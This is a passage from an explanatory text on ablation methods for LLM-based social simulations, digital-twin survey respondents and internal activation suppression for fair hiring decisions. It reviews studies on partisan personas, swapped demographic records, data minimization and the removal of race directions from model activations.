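At each step, an agent saw ten posts. In the main setting, five came from accounts it followed and five from an algorithm that favored the other party. The agent could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposted, it saw the author's biography and follower count and decided whether to follow them. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten runs per condition. Three other inexpensive models gave similar results, although GPT-5.4-mini's cost limited its runs to 200 agents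 and 2,000 steps.

### Different statements affect different answers

Before the simulation, every agent rated both parties on the thermometer, judged whether each party's members were honest, selfish and so on, and said whether it would follow them. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The table combines these answers with the links that formed on the platform afterwards.

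| Outcome | Full persona | Without love and hate | Also without party | Also without vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in feelings between parties | 15 points too large | Matches ANES | Too small | Too small |
| Gap in trait judgments | Near maximum | Unchanged | Smaller | Smaller |
| Preference for following own party | Near maximum | Unchanged | Smaller | Smaller |
| Links to the other party | Almost none | Unchanged | Largest increase | Further increase for Democrats |

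With the full persona, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements brought the agents' feelings toward the parties into line with the survey, but their trait judgments and willingness to follow opponents changed only when party identification was removed too.

How much the model relies on a partisan statement therefore depends on the outcome measured. The researchers would have attributed the exaggeration to the love and hate statements if they had used only feeling thermometers, and to party identification if they had asked only about following. The share of variance in survey answers that party explains also depends on the questions asked.

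The thermometer result is partly circular, because the researchers derived the love and hate statements from thermometer ratings. Suppose a respondent rated Democrats at 90 and Republicans at 10. The persona would then love Democrats and hate Republicans, and a model might reasonably rate them 100 and 0. The gap would grow from 80 points to 100 because the persona left out the exact ratings. The distortion is still real, but it comes as much from how the researchers wrote the persona as from what the model learned about partisans.

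### Biographies and private instructions

Removing partisan statements from the public biographies hardly changed the network, and agents still mostly followed their own party. Removing them from the private personas as well changed the network substantially. The largest shift, which was statistically significant, came after removing love and hate statements along with party identification.

Strong partisans also lost some of their advantage in getting reposts, but that advantage was already tiny. On Larooij and Törnberg's original platform, the correlation between partisanship and reposts was 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance in reposts.

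Michailidis and colleagues conclude that agents' own instructions matter more than how agents perceive each other. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because agents also reveal their politics in their posts, which the model writes from the private persona. An agent sees a biography only after choosing a post to share, when it may already have filtered out posts from the other party. Removing party from the private persona changes both the posts agents write and their preferences when reading them. Having agents with reduced personas read posts by agents with full ones would show how much each change contributes.

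The results weaken the earlier argument about architecture, which Törnberg had co-written. Deleting a few sentences reduced the division far more than any of the six platform changes had. But the earlier experiment may have underestimated the effect of those changes, since its agents had such partisan instructions. Repeating that experiment with reduced personas would be a fairer test. The ablation also has little bearing on another of the earlier findings, that the top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers. A chronological feed reduced that concentration sharply, so the platform's design clearly mattered there.

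Researchers can easily overinterpret these networks. In an earlier version of the ablation, reported in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) found that agents with reduced personas formed tighter clusters, and suggested that friends of friends connect more easily without extreme partisanship. The later study found no statistically significant change in clustering.

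### How the order of removal affects the result

The experiment always removed the love and hate statements first, while the prompt still named the agent's party and vote. One statement can substitute for another, as with party and ideology in the vote studies, so the table can't establish that party identification drives trait judgments or that love and hate statements don't matter for them.

The problem is worse when an outcome is already at its maximum. In an invented example, the love and hate statements together would raise the trait gap by 1.0, the party sentence by 1.0, and the vote sentence by 0.5. These add up to 2.5, but the gap cannot exceed 1.0, so the full persona produces a gap of 1.0. The table shows how much the gap falls at each removal.

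| Method | Love and hate | Party | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove love and hate, then party, then vote | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove vote, then party, then love and hate | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each one separately from the full persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the love and hate statements have exactly the same influence as party, but the first removal order makes the statements look irrelevant and the second makes party look irrelevant.

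Michailidis and colleagues also removed each layer separately and report in an appendix how this affected links between parties. If removing party identification alone increases those links, its effect cannot be due to its place in the order of removal. If removing it alone has no effect, the result is inconclusive, as in the last row of the example.

Three layers, each present or absent, give eight combinations. The cumulative design covers four of them, and removing party and vote separately adds two. The remaining two are personas with only the love and hate statements and personas with only party identification. Testing these too would let researchers calculate each layer's Shapley value. At ten runs per combination, all eight would take 80 runs per model, compared with 40 for the cumulative design.

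Some of the findings don't depend on the order of removal. Removing the love and hate statements changed the simulated users' ratings of the parties even though party and vote were still in the prompt, so the model must have relied on those statements. The combined effect of removing all three layers is also the same in any order.

### Statements that gain weight

To see whether a nonpolitical interest would weaken partisanship, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. Political division stayed the same in every condition. As the researchers removed political statements, agents increasingly followed others who shared their view of soccer. Division over soccer rose unevenly, soon leveled off and never came close to political division.

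This is probably because the remaining statements gained weight. Soccer matters little to an agent that chooses whom to follow by party, but it can decide the choice when party is missing. The 140-character limit on biographies may also have contributed. Removing politics left more room to mention soccer, so other agents may have seen it more often. Counting how many biographies mentioned soccer in each condition would show whether this happened.

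Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, had found a similar gain in weight without removing attributes in sequence. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 personas with a gender, age, race, religion and party. In their most realistic method, the model took on one persona at a time, saw the other personas and their current friends, and chose new friends. The researchers divided the share of friendships between members of different groups by the share expected if friends were chosen at random. A ratio of 1 means the attribute had no effect, and lower ratios mean people more often chose friends like themselves.

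The ratio was 0.34 for party and about 0.8 for gender, race and religion. For age, it was 0.90, based on the average age difference between friends. Party was therefore the strongest influence on friendships by far. This remained true when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the personas, which removed the correlations between party and the other attributes. Party had even more influence with five other models, and no friendships crossed party lines with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

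When the prompt contained only one attribute, that attribute influenced friendships more than it did when the prompt contained all five. When the prompt contained party and one other attribute, each usually had an influence between these two levels. Party still had the strongest influence in every comparison. Chang and colleagues built each of these prompts independently, so the order of removal could not have produced the pattern.

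This also means a single-attribute test can exaggerate how much a model would use that attribute when given a full profile. A model given only people's gender has no other basis for choosing their friends. Chang and colleagues point out that it could in principle have filled in the missing attributes with invented ones and chosen more varied friends, but it apparently didn't.

Adding detail to personas does not easily reduce the influence of party. When Chang and colleagues had a model add interests to each persona, party remained the strongest influence, largely because the interests were political too. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Soccer avoids this problem because the researchers assigned it at random, but one sentence about soccer is a weak test of whether a richer description would help. In a more informative test, Bang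 and colleagues added hobbies and daily routines, which barely reduced the party gap.

### Comparing the agents with real Twitter users

With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party. Michailidis and colleagues compare these figures with 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives in *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks* (Halberstam and Knight, 2016). That study covered 2.2 million Twitter users who followed candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2012.

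The questionnaire figures measure willingness to follow an opponent, while Halberstam and Knight's figures measure the share of followed accounts that belong to opponents. In their data, 33% of the accounts that liberals followed within the network belonged to conservatives. A liberal who follows 99 liberals and one conservative is willing to follow an opponent, but only 1% of that person's links cross party lines. The questionnaire result could therefore be far above 33% and still be realistic.

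The apparent match in the difference between the parties is also misleading. Conservatives made up 64% of the Twitter users, so if everyone had followed accounts at random, 64% of the accounts followed by liberals would have been conservative, and 36% of those followed by conservatives would have been liberal. The actual figures were 33% and 20%, about half as high in both cases. Most of the difference between them comes from the sizes of the groups, so it is poor evidence that real Republicans are more reluctant to follow opponents. Michailidis and colleagues note that a field experiment on Twitter found equally strong preferences in both parties.

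For the links that formed during the simulation, they add a benchmark of 21.5% of links between parties, from *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter* (Gopal, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Republican agents came close to this share without love and hate statements and party identification in their prompts. Democratic agents did so only when their past vote was removed as well. Even a network that matched the benchmark exactly would be strongly divided, with an E-I index of −0.57.

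Legislators are also an unusual comparison group. About 94% of their links were to others in the same state, where Democrats and Republicans have to work together, but only 9.5% of their retweets crossed party lines. The simulated agents could follow someone only after reposting them, so the retweet figure may be at least as relevant as the links. A persona with more partisan statements might have matched that figure better.

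No version of the persona matched every benchmark. With the love and hate statements removed, the agents' feelings toward the parties matched, but almost no links crossed party lines. When the Democratic agents formed enough of those links after further removals, the gap in feelings was too small. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend using an ablation to measure how much a conclusion depends on how the researchers wrote the persona, and warn against using it to find the "correct" persona.

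The warning matters because two errors can cancel out. A model might exaggerate the effect of every partisan statement, while a shortened persona leaves out some of the person's real partisanship. At some point during the removals, the two errors will balance and the result will look realistic. But they may not balance for another outcome or after a change to the feed, and such a simulation is meant to test changes to the feed.

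The study ends with a checklist for researchers who build such simulations. It recommends publishing the exact prompts and the rules that turned survey answers into statements, reporting separate as well as cumulative removals, and comparing the results with several real findings. It also recommends testing other ways of writing the same persona, and cites research in which switching between prose and a bullet list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

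### Survey answers as instructions

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas exaggerate partisanship because a prompt turns every survey answer into an instruction. A survey asks people for a position on each question whether or not they care about it. If someone voted for Biden and then forgot about politics, their persona still includes the sentence "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020", which the model reads before every decision. Even "You never talk about politics" might make politics more prominent, because it mentions the subject.

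The workshop version presented this as the cause. The later study more accurately calls it a possible explanation, because neither experiment varied how much a persona cared about politics while keeping its positions the same. The soccer result only partly supports the idea. It is consistent with statements competing for influence, but if appearing in every prompt were enough to make a statement influential, soccer should have divided the agents about as much as party did. The model evidently also treats some facts as more relevant than others when people decide whom to follow, and the news on the platform gave agents more occasions to consider politics than soccer.

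The researchers suggest building personas from interviews, in which people mention what matters to them. To see whether the source makes a difference, one could build two personas for each person, one from an interview and one from a survey, and remove party from both. If the explanation is right, removing party should change the interview-based agents much less when the person rarely mentioned politics.

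## Giving a survey respondent's simulation someone else's demographic record

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from a real person's demographic record and earlier answers. Market-research firms such as Toluna and Qualtrics sell synthetic panels based on survey respondents' data. Because a twin has the person's own answers on many subjects, it should depend less on labels such as age, race or religion than a short persona does. Researchers have tested this by removing part of the twin's input and by replacing the person's demographic record with someone else's.

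### What hundreds of answers add

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers compared the full twins with twins that received only 14 demographic facts, and with a model that received no information about the person. Their main score was

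accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers) / (length of the answer scale)

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Deleting hundreds of answers lowered accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation fell more clearly, so the answers helped the twins predict differences between people, but the correlation was weak even for twins given all the answers.

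Accuracy is a blunt measure because cautious answers score well. Suppose half of all people answer 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answer 5. A twin that always answers 4 has an accuracy of 0.83, although it can't tell the two groups apart. A twin that chooses between 3 and 5 and is right 60% of the time has an accuracy of 0.87, only slightly higher, even though its answers have a correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, about the same as the full twins.

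The 14 facts also included party and ideology. Without those two, the demographics-only twins would probably have done worse in comparison.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the Pew Research Center gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. The simulated responses produced poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

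Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, has reached similar conclusions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report AI estimates that were within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval, but off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. More data and bigger models did not help. Estimates that are accurate for the whole population can also be far off for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier experiment in which errors on familiar political questions were about four points for the whole population, 10 points on average for subgroups, and up to 30 for the smallest ones. Some of the subgroup error is sampling error in the human poll, since a subgroup of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

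In all these tests, each twin's demographic record and answers came from the same person, so a twin that answered as a typical member of its group could look much like one that drew on what was specific to the individual. To tell the two apart, researchers have to pair one person's record with another person's answers.

### Changing the record and keeping the answers

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave respondents' simulations someone else's demographic record, using two surveys of Americans. They used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality, and 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) module on national identity and citizenship.

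For each question, the model received eight of the person's answers to other questions. A fixed rule selected these answers without regard to their content, and in the Pew survey it skipped questions closely related to the target. The answers stayed the same while the demographic record changed:

| Version | Record in the prompt |
|---|---|
| No record | Only the country |
| Own record | 15 facts about the respondent |
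| Shuffled record | The 15 facts of a randomly chosen respondent |
| Census record | 10 facts about a person in the 2019 American Community Survey |
| Synthetic persona | 4 or 9 facts about an invented American |
| Shortened record | 10, 7 or 4 of the respondent's own facts |

The shuffled version is a swap test that replaces the respondent's whole demographic record with someone else's. Keeping each record intact avoids impossible combinations within it, such as a retired child, but the new record can still conflict with the respondent's answers.

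The 15 facts included age, education, race, income and religion, but not party identification or ideology. The experiment therefore does not directly test the attributes that mattered most in the vote studies, though a person's views on government or inequality can suggest their politics.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on both surveys. They also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, which run on their developers' servers, but only on the Pew survey. For each person, they used the probability that a model gave to each answer option rather than a single answer. As a statistical baseline, they fitted a logistic regression for each question to other respondents' answers, using the same inputs that the language models received.

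### Three uses of a synthetic survey

Researchers can use a synthetic survey to predict individual answers, estimate a population's opinions, or compare groups. Wang and colleagues scored these uses separately and found that the respondent's record mattered much more for some than for others.

For individuals, they used the Brier score:

Brier score = the sum, over all answer options, of (predicted probability − outcome)²

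The outcome is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. If a model assigns 70% probability to the correct option out of two, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Adding the person's own record to the eight answers lowered the median model's score by 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the ISSP.

Population estimates hardly improved either. With the eight answers alone, the models' estimated distributions of opinion were 22 to 51 percentage points away from the real ones, and adding the record reduced this distance by less than one point for the median model. The baseline was only about two points off, but it had learned how other people in the same survey answered the same question.

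The record helped most with differences between groups. Wang and colleagues listed every pair of groups, such as Catholics and atheists, whose answers to a question differed by at least 5 points and by more than chance would explain. There were 1,281 such differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP. A model "reproduced" a difference if its answers for the two groups differed in the same direction and passed the same test. The table gives the Pew survey medians across the eleven open models.

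| Record in the prompt | Improvement in population estimates (points) | Differences reproduced by models | Differences reproduced by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.6% | 41.8% |
| Own, 15 facts | 0.74 | 41.8% | 82.2% |
| Own, 10 facts | 1.07 | 40.0% | 72.8% |
| Own, 7 facts | 0.43 | 34.5% | 68.1% |
| Own, 4 facts | 0.75 | 31.3% | 65.8% |
| Another respondent's, 10 facts | 0.38 | 10.7% | 40.0% |
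| Census record, 10 facts | 0.81 | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 facts | 0.77 | 18.0% | 40.4% |
| Synthetic persona, 9 facts | −0.53 | 15.5% | 39.9% |

With the full record, the median language model reproduced 41.8% of the differences. The regression reproduced the same share using only the eight answers and no demographic information.

A stranger's record improved population estimates about as much as the person's own. This was even clearer when seven of the models received no earlier answers. In the Pew survey, the person's own record then improved the estimates by 10.24 points and a stranger's by 10.21. Much of the benefit evidently comes from having some record in the prompt. The offensiveness study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since mentioning a rater's demographics seemed to make models predict more disagreement, but the study did not use swapped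 profiles, so it can't confirm it.

GPT-6.1 Terra was an exception. Its population estimates improved by 2.51 points with the right record but by only 0.82 with someone else's, so the finding that almost any record works about as well as the right one may not hold for other commercial models.

The language models reproduced group differences less well with a stranger's record than with no record. When all 15 facts were shuffled, the median share of Pew differences they reproduced fell from 22.6% to 11.6%. Strangers' records barely hurt the baseline in the table because Wang and colleagues refitted it for each version, which let it learn to disregard those records. The language models were not refitted, so this part of the comparison mixes deletion at query time with retraining, as the German election study did.

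### Sorting the same answers twice

The shuffled records also make it possible to find out where a model's group differences come from. Take income as an example. The regrouping test works like this:

1. Keep each respondent's eight answers and replace the record with a randomly chosen respondent's. Someone who earns $40,000 may now have a record with an income above $100,000.
2. Have the model answer the target question for everyone.
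3. Sort the model's answers by the respondents' real incomes and calculate the difference between income groups.
4. Sort the same answers by the incomes stated in the prompts and calculate the difference again.

Because the records are assigned at random, respondents given a high-income record have, on average, the same earlier answers as those given a low-income one. Apart from chance, any difference in step 4 therefore comes from the record, and any difference in step 3 comes from the earlier answers.

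In the Pew survey, respondents with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's answers, the difference was 51 points when Wang and colleagues sorted them by the income in the prompt, and 2 points when they sorted them by the respondents' real income.

Sorting the models' answers by the record in the prompt reproduced 36% of the group differences overall in the Pew survey and 25% in the ISSP. Sorting them by the real person's own record reproduced 12% in both. As a check, the researchers took answers that the models had given without any record and sorted them by the records that shuffling would have assigned. This reproduced about 1%, so chance explains almost none of the 36%.

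Wang and colleagues use the term "label-following" for this pattern, in which the demographic label in the prompt contributes more to a model's group differences than the person's own answers do. The word "label" is slightly too narrow, because a simulation given a stranger's high income also gets that stranger's education, age and race. The 51 points therefore measure the effect of the whole record and may be partly due to those other facts.

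Most of the differences that models produced with the correct records did not depend on matching each record to the right respondent. When the records were shuffled and the answers were grouped by the record in the prompt, 80% of the differences still appeared in the Pew survey and 57% in the ISSP.

### Why deleting the record does not reveal this

In an invented example, two models predict share ownership among richer and poorer respondents. Both predict a 40-point gap between the two groups with the correct record and a 20-point gap without it, so deleting the record doesn't reveal any difference in how the models use it.

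| Difference between income groups | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own record | 40 | 40 |
| No record | 20 | 20 |
| Shuffled record, sorted by income in the prompt | 20 | 40 |
| Shuffled record, sorted by real income | 20 | 0 |

Model A combines information from the record and the person's answers. Model B uses the answers only when the record is missing. A researcher who only deleted the record would see both models lose 20 points and might conclude that each relied equally on the record and the answers.

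The real models look more like Model B. With only the eight answers and no record, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the Pew differences. Adding a stranger's record to the prompt cut that share by about half. Some of this decline may occur because the mismatched records add noise, which makes real differences harder to detect.

Mismatched prompts can be unnatural. A prompt might pair a person's worries about paying bills with a six-figure income, and a model that relies on the record in such a case might still use the answers when the two agree. Another comparison in the study used each person's own record, so there was no mismatch. Without any earlier answers, seven of the models reproduced a median of 40.4% of the Pew differences, and adding eight answers raised this only to 41.8%. That comparison is ambiguous on its own, because a model may rely more on the record when it has no answers.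 Together with the regrouping test, it is strong evidence that the answers contributed little to the group differences.

Following the label can produce correct predictions, since income does predict who owns shares. The statistical baseline shows how much better a model could have done with the same prompt. For the regrouping test, Wang and colleagues fitted the regression to matching records and then gave it shuffled ones, as they had with the language models. The regression also followed the label, but when its predictions were sorted by the real person, they still reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew survey and 15% in the ISSP, compared with 12% for the median language model. The Pew respondents' answers therefore contained a good deal of information that the language models failed to use. The ISSP answers contained much less, so a model could hardly avoid relying on the record.

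The distinction matters for validating synthetic panels. Companies and researchers often check, as Argyle and colleagues did for GPT-3, whether the simulation reproduces known relationships between people's attributes and their answers. A model can pass much of that check even when its simulated respondents are given strangers' records. The panel then adds little to what the model already associated with each group, and a client who pays for twins of real people gets something close to the invented personas that twins were supposed to improve on.

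Wang and colleagues report the regrouping results only for the open models, several of which are older and much weaker than today's leading systems. They also used only one random shuffle and one prompt format. However, shuffling made group comparisons worse for all three commercial models, as we would expect if those models were following the labels.

### Removing facts from the record

The ablation shortened the records in three cumulative steps. The first cut them from 15 facts to 10 by removing religious affiliation, attendance at services, born-again identification, parenthood and whether the person lived in a metropolitan area. The second removed marital status, employment and income, and the third removed race, citizenship and place of birth. Region, sex, age and education stayed in every version.

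After the first cut, which removed religion, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%. The share of all Pew differences it reproduced fell only from 41.8% to 40.0%, so that total alone would make religion seem unimportant. Across the series of cuts, the share reproduced fell by 7.6 to 14.0 points for differences on the removed attributes and by at most 2.5 points for differences on attributes that stayed in the prompt.

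Measuring only overall accuracy can therefore miss most of the damage from removing a sensitive characteristic, because the removal makes comparisons between the groups defined by that characteristic less accurate. The vote studies found small losses from removing single attributes, but they might have missed similar damage.

With ten facts, the baseline still reproduced half of the religious differences, so the respondents' answers and remaining attributes contained usable proxies for religion. The language models made less use of these proxies than the baseline did. People usually worry that a model will recover a deleted attribute through proxies, as when an employer removes religion from an application. But a pollster who deletes religion for privacy would be glad if the religious differences survived.

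The researchers removed the three religious facts together, so the fall from 23% to 13% can't be attributed to affiliation alone. They also tried only one order of removal, so the drop from removing race, for instance, may depend on income having been removed first.

### Flattened and reversed attitudes

Even with the full record, 55% of the real differences between groups did not appear in the models' predictions, pooled over both surveys and all eleven open models. Those that appeared were usually too small. The median difference was about a fifth of its real size, so a 20-point gap among people became a gap of about 4 points. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. About one in nine of the differences the models produced were in the wrong direction.

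The errors were much worse for the Pew questions that the researchers classed as attitudes, such as views on the government's responsibilities, than for those they classed as circumstances, such as debts and savings.

| Differences in the Pew survey | Reproduced by the median model | Reproduced by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, all 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, all 807 | 22% | 77% |
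| Circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models following demographic labels can still predict people's circumstances because these depend closely on income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. That can't be the whole explanation, since the regression recovered most attitude differences from the same inputs. The language models seem to lack, or fail to apply, reliable knowledge of how these groups differ in their views. The split between circumstances and attitudes was exploratory, and the idea for it came from looking at the results by race, so it needs a test on another survey.

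Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that the government should not give priority to reducing economic inequality. Seven of the eleven models flattened this gap to 5 points or less, although race was in the prompt. The baseline's gap was 17 points.

For religion, the typical attitude difference vanished in the simulations. The median ratio of simulated to real difference was 0.63 for circumstances and 0.00 for attitudes. The models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide adequate retirement income, but seven models ranked atheists above Catholics. About a quarter of the differences by religious affiliation that the models produced in the Pew survey had the wrong sign.

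The models did even worse on ethnic origin in the ISSP. The median ratio was 0.01, and almost half of the differences they predicted were in the wrong direction. For example, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry matters for being truly American, but six models predicted the opposite. These models may have relied on a stereotype that people with deeper roots in a country care more about ancestry. The baseline reversed none of these ethnic differences, so the error did not come from the respondents' answers.

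In each of five model families, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. The best model reproduced about 60%, well below the baseline's 82%.

Average error is a poor guide to these mistakes. Adding the record to Llama 3.1 8B's prompts brought its group differences 1.9 points closer to the real ones on average, but it also increased the number of reversed differences by 104.

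### Exaggerated in one study, flattened in another

Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, as did the models in several earlier studies of party, but the models in *Necessary for What?* mostly shrank them. Differences in how the studies collected answers may explain much of this conflict. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of "yes" for one group and 40% for another. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a difference of 20 points. If the model instead gives one answer per person and always chooses the likelier option, everyone in the first group says "yes", everyone in the second says "no", and the difference is 100 points. Pew's twins gave one answer each, and Wang and colleagues note that this can turn a common attitude into a near-unanimous one.

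Another likely reason is that the records Wang and colleagues used included neither party nor ideology, and models exaggerate party differences in particular.

The subject of the question matters too. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models also erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services. This may not contradict the finding that models preserve differences in circumstances such as debts and savings, because those follow much more directly from a person's income than access to services does.

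Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average. This counts heavily against using such answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the models misjudge how groups differ. If a model puts support for a policy at 80% in one group and 70% in another, when the real figures are 55% and 45%, it gets the 10-point difference exactly right. Assigning both groups the average of 50% would still be far more accurate. Errors like this, which shift every group's figure in the same direction, could be large, because the population estimates in the Pew and ISSP experiments were far from the real figures.

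### What the duty to minimize data requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, a principle known as data minimization. Using specially protected data, such as religion and ethnic origin, requires a stronger justification. Both surveys covered Americans, so the regulation may not apply to these particular records. But a European pollster who wanted to build digital twins would have to answer the same question of why the record is needed.

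Wang and colleagues argue that whether a respondent's demographic record is necessary depends on the estimate. They count it as necessary if it produces a better estimate than the earlier answers alone and than any record belonging to someone else. By this test, the record is mostly unnecessary for population estimates from the open models, because a public census record works about as well. It is necessary for group comparisons. A pollster could therefore withhold the record when estimating a national total, and disclose religion but not income when comparing religious groups.

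Pollsters can still compare groups if they withhold the record from the model, because they already know each respondent's religion and can sort the simulated answers by it. However, the comparison is less accurate.

The case for disclosing religion and ethnic origin is weaker than the necessity test suggests, because a record can improve a comparison without making it useful. If the typical religious difference in predicted attitudes is zero even when the model is given everyone's religion, disclosing religion to measure such differences exposes the respondents and achieves almost nothing for the pollster. Wang and colleagues note that the people who lose privacy are also the people affected by the error. Their test would work better as a legal argument if it included a minimum standard of accuracy, and they do say that a case for disclosure has to state how accurate the comparisons must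 be.

Shortening the record also protects privacy less than one might expect. The table shows how many of the 1,000 Pew respondents had a combination of facts that nobody else in the full public file of 6,878 people shared.

| Facts in the record | Unique by the record alone | Unique by the record and eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.0% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| 7 | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 99.5% |
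| 15 | 94.5% | 100% |

Region, sex, age group and education divide people into a few hundred types at most, and eight survey answers split each type into many smaller groups. A respondent who is unique in this file is not necessarily identifiable among all Americans, because a typical combination of the four facts fits about 1.5 million adults and an outsider would also have to know how the person had answered. But a pollster who removes eleven facts and keeps the eight answers has not made the prompt anonymous. Removing the whole record reduces the share of unique respondents far more than shortening it does.

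Wang and colleagues recommend that survey organizations audit a model on questions that people have already answered. The organization would run the model with no record, the right record and a shuffled one, and apply the regrouping test alongside a statistical baseline. For each attribute and type of question, it would count the differences that the model reproduces, misses or reverses. It would then choose the version that discloses the least information among those that are accurate enough.

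Twins that pass such an audit may still fail it on new questions. Those questions are the reason to build twins, since a regression predicts answers better when people have already answered the question. No baseline can be fitted to a question nobody has answered, and a respondent's old answers may be less relevant to the new subject, which could make the model follow the label even more. A panel could measure this by also putting some of its new questions to real respondents, and could use their answers to correct the simulated ones.

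## Removing an attribute inside the model instead of from the prompt

Some proxies for an attribute are too useful to delete from a prompt. An employer can remove a candidate's name and race from a résumé, but removing the college would also hide something the employer needs to know. Researchers with access to a model's internals can leave the prompt unchanged and suppress what the model computes about the candidate's race, whether that comes from a name, a college or an explicit statement. This internal ablation can test whether a model uses an attribute that it has only inferred from the prompt.

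### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold the results of the computation so far. A characteristic such as gender often affects many of them. To find the pattern, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in gender, subtract one set of activations from the other and average the differences. The result, called a direction, gives each activation a weight, and the weighted sum tends to be higher for one gender than for the other.

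Let h be an activation and u the direction, scaled to length 1. The product h·u then measures how much of the direction the activation contains. To suppress it, researchers replace h with

h′ = h − α (h·u) u

while the model is running. With α = 1, this removes the direction exactly, because h′·u = 0. In general, h′·u = (1 − α)(h·u), so α = 2 reverses the direction, and α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as strong.

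Researchers can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to a recognizable topic or kind of word. Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution to the activations.

### Race inferred from a college

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied internal ablation to hiring. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the prompt also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage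 points.

The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the race and gender directions. They then suppressed these directions at every layer of four open models while the models read the résumés. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every test, and typically to less than 1.

In another test, the researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and suppressing the race direction removed most of that preference. The researchers had found the direction without using any colleges, so the result is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it. If the models had preferred Howard for its location or prestige, suppressing race should have made little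 difference.

The intervention may have shrunk the gap simply by damaging the models, but two checks make this less likely. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A further check would be whether the models still preferred strong résumés to weak ones by as much as before.

Karvonen and Marks set h·u to the midpoint between the two groups' averages rather than to zero, because in early trials zeroing left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Suppose h·u averages 8 for men's résumés and 12 for women's. Setting it to either 0 or the midpoint, 10, hides the difference, but 0 is a value the model may never have encountered, while 10 keeps the activations close to normal. The choice resembles the one between deleting a line from a prompt and writing "Not Recorded", except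 that an unnatural activation is harder to notice than an odd sentence.

### Film recommendations without a stated identity

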